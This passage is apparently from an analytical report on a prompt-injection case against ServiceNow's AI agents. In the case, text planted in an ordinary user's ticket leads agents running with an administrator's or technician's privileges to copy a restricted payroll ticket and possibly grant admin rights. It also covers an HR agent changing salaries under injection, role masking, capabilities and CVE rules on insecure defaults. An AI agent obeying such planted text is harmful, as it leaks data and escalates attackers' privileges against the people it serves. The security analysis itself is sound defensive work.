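By default, Ruth's agents use her permissions, which determine how much they can read. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* describes agents as "subject to the same ACL limitations as standard users". The agents in Costello's test were under these limits, but the theft still succeeded because nothing checked who had written the instruction. AppOmni considers it critical that the planted text took effect with the reader's privileges instead of the author's.

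### Hardy's compiler and the two tickets

The term "confused deputy", which David C applied to prompt injection, comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. That directory also contained the company's billing file. Anyone running the compiler could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using.

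Costello's test doesn't perfectly match Hardy's case. Hardy's user ran the compiler and exploited a permission that belonged to the compiler. Costello's ordinary user ran nothing, and the agents had only the permissions of the administrator who invoked them. Hardy mentions this second problem in passing, noting that anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, which is how Trojan horses work.

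*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent can reach a resource that the user giving the command can't. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the HR database. Running the agent with the employee's permissions, as ServiceNow does by default, prevents this. It doesn't prevent Costello's attack, which isn't a confused deputy attack by this definition because the administrator could read both tickets.

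*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any injected text that makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Costello's attack fits this definition, and ServiceNow's default does nothing to prevent it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example much like the two tickets. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service can confirm that the caller's credential is valid but can't detect that a stranger's message caused the call. ServiceNow's database had the same problem when the update to INC0000002 arrived.

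### Dynamic users and AI users

Ruth can leave an agent as a dynamic user, which has the invoking user's permissions, or run it as an AI user, which has fixed roles. Which is safer depends on who invokes the agent. Suppose she creates an AI user with the itil role. If Nadia can invoke that agent, she can ask it for the payroll ticket. If Owen invokes it, the choice makes little difference because he already has the itil role. If Ruth invokes it, the AI user is safer because the agent no longer has her admin role, so planted text can't get it to use that role to make Nadia an administrator.

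A fixed account also suits agents that start without a user's request. Amanda Grady, who manages ServiceNow's AI platform products, said in an interview published by SiliconANGLE (2026) that a fully autonomous agent needs "its own distinct identity" and its own permissions. This is reasonable, but it can make an attack easier. If an agent starts whenever someone files a ticket, and its AI user can read every incident, Nadia doesn't have to wait for a colleague to open her ticket.

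ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) says that tools "always run as dynamic users", which seems to defeat the purpose of an AI user. The statement probably means that a tool takes its permissions from the agent that calls it. According to the same page, an agent called by a workflow can inherit the roles of the workflow's AI user.

### When ServiceNow added the access settings

ServiceNow introduced AI users in Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1, updates to two of its 2025 releases. The same updates required a choice of who may discover and use each agent. Screenshots in Chen's article have file names that correspond to 9 September 2025, so the updates probably came out around then.

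It isn't clear whether Costello ran his test before or after that. AppOmni's November article says only that he found the behaviour "earlier this year". He wrote that agents use the invoking user's privileges "unless otherwise configured", which suggests he knew about the alternative by the time he published.

The compulsory choice wouldn't have stopped him either way, because it creates an ACL that only determines who can start the agent. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) warns against assuming that this ACL also controls what the agent does.

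Role masking restricts what a running agent can do, but ServiceNow didn't release it until December 2025, with Yokohama Patch 11 and Zurich Patch 4.

### What role masking takes away

Role masking gives each agent a list of approved roles. An agent running as a dynamic user gets only the roles that are both on the list and assigned to the invoking user. Workflows and skills can have lists too, and each list can only remove roles. For a skill that an agent uses within a workflow, the result is:

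roles available = user's roles ∩ workflow's list ∩ agent's list ∩ skill's list

The symbol ∩ means "the roles that both sides share". If Ruth has the admin and itil roles and an agent's list contains only itil, the agent has only itil when it works for her. When it works for Nadia, who lacks itil, it has neither role, because the list can't give an agent a role that its user lacks.

Role masking depends on a system property, `identity.agent.role_masking.enabled`. ServiceNow lists its default value as true and its fallback value as false. The fallback presumably applies when the property is missing, since ServiceNow tells administrators to make sure that it exists. ServiceNow says the risks of running without masking include privilege escalation, and rates their severity 5, or "Medium", on CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities. That seems low for a weakness that could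 help a ticket's author become an administrator, but ServiceNow was rating the setting in general, not Costello's attack.

Masking is also a required step in setting up an agent to run as a dynamic user. However, an administrator with the right elevated access can bypass it for a particular agent by ticking a box called "allow all roles", according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* (2026). ServiceNow advises against this.

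With masking on, the two-ticket attack could still work, because both agents need access to incidents to do their jobs. In its list of available agents, ServiceNow (2026) suggests adding the itil role to an agent's approved roles for this purpose. If itil is the only approved role for both agents, planted text can't make them use Ruth's admin role to promote Nadia. But itil is enough to let them read INC0000001 and copy it into INC0000002.

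The table shows what Nadia could get under each arrangement, assuming the agents have the necessary tools, the tools run autonomously, and she can invoke an agent herself.

| Agent's identity | Nadia asks the agent directly | Owen's agent reads her ticket | Ruth's agent reads her ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic user, no masking | Only tickets she can already see | The payroll text | The payroll text, and possibly the admin role |
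| Dynamic user, limited to itil | Only tickets she can already see | The payroll text | The payroll text |
| AI user with itil | The payroll text | The payroll text | The payroll text |

A masked dynamic user is the best of the three options, and Ruth has good reason to use it. But it makes no difference when Owen invokes the agent, and technicians like him probably open far more tickets than she does.

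She could protect the payroll text by keeping payroll matters in a separate table that requires a payroll role, and leaving that role off the agents' lists. The lookup would then fail. This only works for information that employees put in that table, and the payroll manager at Ruth's company pasted the salaries into an ordinary incident about a broken spreadsheet.

Masking can also fail if a script used as a tool doesn't enforce ACLs. Chen recommends that these scripts call `GlideRecordSecure`, since the more common `GlideRecord` doesn't enforce ACLs by itself. A script that uses `GlideRecord` might reach records that the agent's remaining roles don't cover. A role list can also be too strict. If Ruth's account had only the admin role, a strict reading of ServiceNow's rule would leave her agent without itil, and it might not be able to open the tickets she asked about. She might then add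 admin to the list to get the agent working, which would undo most of the protection.

### Whether the mask follows a request to another agent

According to ServiceNow's documentation, the software first checks whether the user may start the workflow and applies the workflow's mask, then does the same for the agent, and then for the tool. All these checks are based on roles. The documented sequence covers a workflow calling an agent and an agent calling a tool, but not one agent recruiting another through discovery.

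This leaves open which roles the second agent starts with. It might start with the roles the first agent had left after masking, in which case a strict list on the categorising agent would also limit every agent it recruited. Or it might start again with all of Ruth's roles and apply only its own list.

The difference matters most for the admin role. Suppose Ruth publishes an agent that manages role assignments, and its list includes admin because the agent needs that role to do its job. If the categorising agent's limits carry over, planted text that recruits the role agent can't make use of admin. If they don't, Nadia could become an administrator, even though Ruth had limited the agent that read the ticket to itil. *Delegation Without Trust* includes this kind of failure, in which authority doesn't shrink as agents delegate work, among the threats that a system of agents has to address.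 The difference hardly matters for copying a ticket, since both agents need itil.

### The salary test

ServiceNow's technology chief, Pat Casey, has also argued for restricting what agents may do. After an HR agent changed employees' salaries in a 2025 test, he blamed the agent's permissions, not the model's intent. According to Cross, the company's security team found the weakness by trying prompt injection.

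Cross doesn't report whose permissions the agent used, so the test is hard to compare with Costello's. If an ordinary employee had typed the request and the agent had run as a dynamic user, the ACLs should have blocked the change. Perhaps the tester's account could already edit salaries. Otherwise, the agent must have had wider permissions than the tester, as Hardy's compiler did, or used a tool that didn't enforce the ACLs.

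Cross's article recommends giving an agent that answers questions about leave read-only access to leave balances and no way to change pay. This would have prevented the salary changes without interfering with the agent's job, which didn't include changing salaries. The advice is less useful for the two tickets, because reading one ticket and updating another is ordinary work for the record management agent. An administrator who removed every unnecessary permission would still leave the ones the attack uses.

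### Permissions for a single task

If Ruth's permissions are too broad, she might wish the agent could use only those she shares with Nadia, the ticket's author. The copying would then fail because Nadia can't read INC0000001, but the categorising would fail too because she can't change her ticket's category. Other legitimate requests would often fail for the same reason, since people file tickets largely because they can't do the work themselves.

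Hardy's remedy was to replace such permissions with capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The user who named the billing file would have had no capability for it, so their request couldn't have made the compiler overwrite it. Tymshare had first tried letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two.

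At the help desk, Ruth's request to categorise INC0000002 would give the agent capabilities for that ticket alone. The agent could learn the payroll ticket's number from the planted text, but it couldn't use the number to open that ticket.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Software outside the model checks every operation that would move data, and an agent that takes on part of a task gets only the data, operations and destinations it needs for that part. In one example, an agent is formatting a contract summary for a user when injected text makes it try to send data to an outside web address. The software blocks the transfer because the address isn't among the agent's permitted destinations, and the user still gets the summary.

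Controlling where the agent sends its output is especially useful when a task involves many tickets. If Owen wants to find duplicates of Nadia's ticket, the agent may have to read every incident in the queue, including the payroll manager's. That would be fairly safe if the agent could send its answer only to Owen's chat, which Nadia can't see. Role masking can't impose that limit, because the agent's approved roles stay the same whether Owen asks it to compare tickets or to rewrite one.

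## Who should answer for the default settings

Ruth decides which roles an agent may use, but she may never have decided to let the categorising agent call on the record management agent. ServiceNow's defaults connected the two agents when she published them. If a planted ticket then exposed the payroll text, ServiceNow could argue that she was free to change the settings, and her company could answer that it had never chosen them.

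### The vendor's duty to ship safe settings

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, puts responsibility for default settings mainly on the vendor. In October 2023 it issued guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries. In the version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a product is "secure by default" if it resists common attacks as supplied, at no extra charge and without further work by the customer. Customers may loosen the settings, but the product should warn them that this raises the risk.

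The agencies' reason is that IT staff are often overloaded and have little time to work out what each setting means for security. In an article on the same principles, CISA adds that a customer's safety shouldn't depend on carrying out a complex hardening guide. AppOmni's advice to Now Assist customers is also a hardening guide, though a short one.

The guidance applies to AI software and describes something very like agent discovery. Manufacturers often turn features on to make them easy to use, which also exposes customers who don't need them. The agencies suggest that manufacturers work through likely attacks before deciding what to turn on, or make optional features easier for administrators to find. ServiceNow could, for example, leave agents unconnected and offer to connect them on the page where Ruth publishes the second agent.

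The guidance isn't binding, and it calls for protection only against the most prevalent threats. ServiceNow would have a weak defence if it argued that planted tickets weren't one of them. Nobody had reported a real attack that used a planted ticket to make ServiceNow's agents recruit each other, but prompt injection in general was well known by 2025 and ServiceNow already had a filter for it. A better defence is that the agencies object to the burden falling "solely" on the customer, which leaves the customer with some of it.

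### What only the customer knows

Cloud providers and their customers usually divide security work under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider secures the software and the servers, while the customer secures its own accounts, permissions and settings. On this view, grouping agents is Ruth's job.

A customer's administrator knows things that ServiceNow can't. For example, she may know that the payroll manager pastes salaries into ordinary incidents, or that technicians use the record management agent all day. The AI Agent Index classes ServiceNow's customers as designers with full control over how they build an agent.

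Government agencies also expect customers to do some of the work. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents, naming privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance recommends that organisations build in security controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. Ruth might therefore publish the categorising agent first and add the record management agent only after considering what the two could do together.

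AppOmni recommends that customers review new agents before deploying them and retire unused ones. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for overseeing a company's AI systems, can require approval for new agents and flags any idle for more than 90 days. ServiceNow couldn't easily do this review itself, because it can't tell whether an idle agent is abandoned or waiting for the annual audit.

All of this supports letting Ruth decide, but it doesn't support ServiceNow's default. If only she knows which agents should cooperate, ServiceNow was guessing when it grouped all of an assistant's agents into one team.

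Since 2025, ServiceNow has required administrators to choose which people may use an agent before they finish setting it up. It could also require them to choose which other agents may use it. A busy administrator might tick every box to get to the next page. The company's tickets would then be no safer, but the company would have made the choice itself.

ServiceNow also knows what the tools in its ready-made agents can do, which Ruth may not. It could have connected the agents that only look things up and left out any that can rewrite records. Ruth would have trouble working out what the tools can do from published material. The AI Agent Index found no safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents, and couldn't establish which guardrails run in the background. ServiceNow may have tested the agents privately, but private tests don't help a customer decide which ones to connect.

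### How the CVE rules treat an unsafe default

The international CVE Program catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. The organisations that assign the numbers include ServiceNow and many other software makers. Each maker usually gets to decide first whether a flaw in its own products receives a number.

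The programme's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one, and doesn't require a programming mistake. Costello's test fits this fairly well, since the ACLs denied the ordinary user access to INC0000001 and the user read its text anyway. The behaviour could therefore be a vulnerability even if it was intended.

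The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), in force when AppOmni published, recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. They recommend against this when an authorised user has made a well-documented or commonly understood change to a default. Both are recommendations, so ServiceNow could decline to assign a CVE number without breaking the rules.

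How these rules apply depends on the update tool's execution mode, which has not been published. If ServiceNow supplied the tool in autonomous mode, an administrator could have exposed their company just by publishing two ready-made agents, and the 2025 rules favour assigning a CVE number. If Costello switched the tool to autonomous mode himself, the attack required the customer to make a documented change, and ServiceNow had a much better case for refusing a number.

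Guardian's failure to stop the planted text wouldn't count as a vulnerability by itself. The 2025 rules generally exclude ways of getting past a detector, unless the vendor says the product detects a specific pattern and it fails to do so. ServiceNow warns customers that Guardian can miss attacks.

People had argued about cloud defaults for some time before the Now Assist exploit. In 2024, *The CVE program's new rules*, by the security company Semgrep, said many people felt strongly that misconfigurations and known insecure defaults in cloud services don't deserve CVE numbers. The programme doesn't allow numbering authorities to refuse a number solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI.

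In August 2026 the CVE Program expanded its advice on defaults. It acknowledges in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) that decisions about defaults can be complicated and tend to cause disputes. The table shows how the new tests apply to Costello's finding.

| Situation | Recommendation in the 2026 rules | How it applies to agent discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A default causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour | Treat it as a vulnerability | Fits well. ServiceNow's definition of "discoverable" mentions requests from users but not from other agents |
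| A default enables direct exploitation | Treat it as a vulnerability | Unclear. The attack also needs an autonomous tool and a model that follows the planted text |
| A default is consistently well documented and widely known | The authority may decide it isn't a vulnerability | Fits poorly. AppOmni found that users often didn't realise their agents were in one team |
| An authorised user made a well-documented change to a default | Don't treat it as a vulnerability | Fits only if someone made the update tool autonomous |

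The first test is the most damaging for ServiceNow, because it doesn't depend on the unpublished execution mode. ServiceNow could also have fixed the documentation easily. A clear warning on the publishing page would have made the default much less surprising, though no safer.

The new rules don't apply to numbers that authorities have already assigned. Costello's planted-ticket finding doesn't appear to have one, so that restriction wouldn't prevent a new request. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it. AppOmni doesn't mention asking for a number or disputing ServiceNow's answer, so ServiceNow may never have had to apply the rules to this finding. If it did and couldn't reach a clear decision, the programme advises assigning a number.

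The 2026 rules may also give a vendor that wants to avoid a CVE number a reason to leave an unsafe default alone, or to present the safer setting as a new feature. Under the rules, if a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should accept that the vulnerability existed.

### Other products with unsafe defaults

Unsafe defaults are common enough to have their own entry in the CWE list, a catalogue of types of software weakness that the non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure defaults that a vendor expects an administrator to change. MITRE writes that developers often choose open, easy-to-use settings because they assume the administrator can or should change them. The *CWE-1188* page in GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists 504 vulnerabilities of this type.

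Agent discovery doesn't match the entry perfectly, because ServiceNow seems to have expected most customers to leave it on. But two earlier cases show that a default can receive a CVE number even if the vendor documents it well or provides a setting to change it.

The first concerns Apache CouchDB, a database program. According to CIRCL's *CWE 1188*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, an attacker could gain administrator privileges on an improperly secured default installation without logging in. The flaw received a CVE number in 2022, even though CouchDB's documentation had always recommended ways to secure an installation, including a firewall.

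The second concerns Misskey, a social media platform. Its developers had added a setting to stop attackers from bypassing limits on login attempts, but gave it an insecure default. CIRCL lists the resulting vulnerability, published in December 2025. The developers fixed it by changing the default. Users could have protected themselves by changing the setting before the fix, just as Ruth could have split her agents into separate teams.

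ServiceNow could fairly reply that the attacks on CouchDB and Misskey were more direct, since the attacker didn't have to wait for anyone. Nadia's attack works only if a colleague starts an agent on her ticket and the model follows her instructions.

### Why BodySnatcher received a number

Costello reported BodySnatcher, the flaw that let an outsider impersonate ServiceNow users, on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it by 30 October. According to the CVE Program's record (2026), ServiceNow reserved the number CVE-2025-12420 five days after the report and published the details on 12 January 2026. It rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. CISA added its assessment two days later, listing no known exploitation but describing the possible technical impact as total.

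| | BodySnatcher | The planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | A user's email address | An ordinary account, and a colleague with wider access who starts an agent |
| What went wrong | ServiceNow accepted the attacker as someone else | An agent followed text that its user hadn't written |
| Where the weakness came from | Software that ServiceNow supplied | Defaults, the tools' execution mode and the language model |
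| Legitimate use of the behaviour | None | Agents help each other finish tasks |
| ServiceNow's response | A fix, a number and notices to customers | A documentation update |

ServiceNow had good reasons to treat BodySnatcher and agent discovery differently. No customer wants strangers to be able to act as its administrator, so ServiceNow could close the BodySnatcher route for everyone. Turning off discovery for everyone would have disrupted companies that relied on it. BodySnatcher was also more urgent, since the attacker needed no account and no help from an employee.

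But the distinction between a bug and a setting is less clear than it appears in the table, because BodySnatcher also involved a default. AppOmni writes that the attack would have failed at the impersonation stage if ServiceNow had required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity, by default. Customers could have turned that requirement on, but ServiceNow still treated fixing the flaw as its own responsibility.

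ServiceNow classified BodySnatcher as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The same label would fit a categorising agent that runs with all of an administrator's roles when it needs to change only three fields. This makes "intended" a less satisfying explanation for treating the two differently, although the category is too broad for the overlap to prove that ServiceNow was inconsistent.

ServiceNow's best argument is that discovery, unlike impersonation, is useful. The 2026 CVE rules partly allow for this argument because they recommend considering common use cases. But they don't exempt useful defaults, and a useful feature can still surprise the people who have it switched on.

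### The removal of the record management agent

AppOmni says ServiceNow removed the record management agent as part of its immediate response to BodySnatcher. The removal probably happened around the end of October 2025, about three weeks before AppOmni published the planted-ticket test. The November article describes the agent in the present tense and doesn't mention the removal. A customer who tried to repeat the test from the article may have found that one of the two agents was gone.

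Costello found the behaviour while the agent existed, so its removal doesn't undermine his result. The removal probably did reduce the risk that the exact pair he tested posed to customers by the time they read about it. AppOmni calls the removal a "point-in-time" fix and warns that customers can build equally powerful agents themselves. If Ruth publishes her own agent that can update any ticket, the categorising agent could recruit that one instead.

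ServiceNow's August 2026 documentation still describes a record management agent. ServiceNow may have restored the agent in a safer form, or the documentation may describe an agent that new systems no longer include. Ruth would have to check whether her own system has it.

It isn't clear how much the original agent could do, either. In its November article, AppOmni said the agent could only work with tables that extend the task table, but its January article didn't mention that limit. The January description must be right for the version Costello used in October, because that agent created a user account, which isn't a kind of task. The November article may describe an earlier version, or AppOmni may have simplified the description.

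The difference affects how dangerous the defaults were. Recruiting the agent could expose or alter tickets and similar records if it had the narrower reach, and might also create an administrator if it had the wider one. If the researcher who found the problem described the agent's reach in two different ways, ServiceNow could hardly expect Ruth to know the agent's limits.

The episode also shows that ServiceNow can act much more easily than its customers can. It removed one agent from customers' systems within days, or at most weeks. If it had left the job to them, every administrator would have needed to hear about the problem, find the agent and switch it off.

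### Whether ServiceNow has changed its position

ServiceNow has tightened several defaults since AppOmni's findings, including those for access to agents, role masking and possibly Guardian.

These changes are consistent with ServiceNow's 2025 position. They restrict who can start an agent, what roles it has and what text reaches it, but they don't prevent one agent from calling another. ServiceNow could make them and still regard discovery as a good feature that needs better protection around it. It hasn't publicly linked any of the changes to the planted-ticket test.

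ServiceNow kept developing the way agents help one another. According to its Zurich release notes, the patch that introduced role masking also added the Orchestrator's scheduling mode for requests between agents. Costello's agents could already get help from other agents, so this may have been a rewrite of an existing mechanism.

A later Zurich patch added an option, off by default, to apply form rules such as required fields to changes made by AI. The option wouldn't have stopped Costello's test, since a copied description is valid text, but its default setting suggests that ServiceNow still prefers to let customers opt in to some controls.

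There is no sign that the two disputed defaults have changed. The Zurich release notes, which run to Patch 9, don't list a new default for team grouping or discoverability. According to ServiceNow's later documentation, agents are still discoverable by default, but Ruth can't tell from it whether publishing two agents to the same assistant still puts them in one team.
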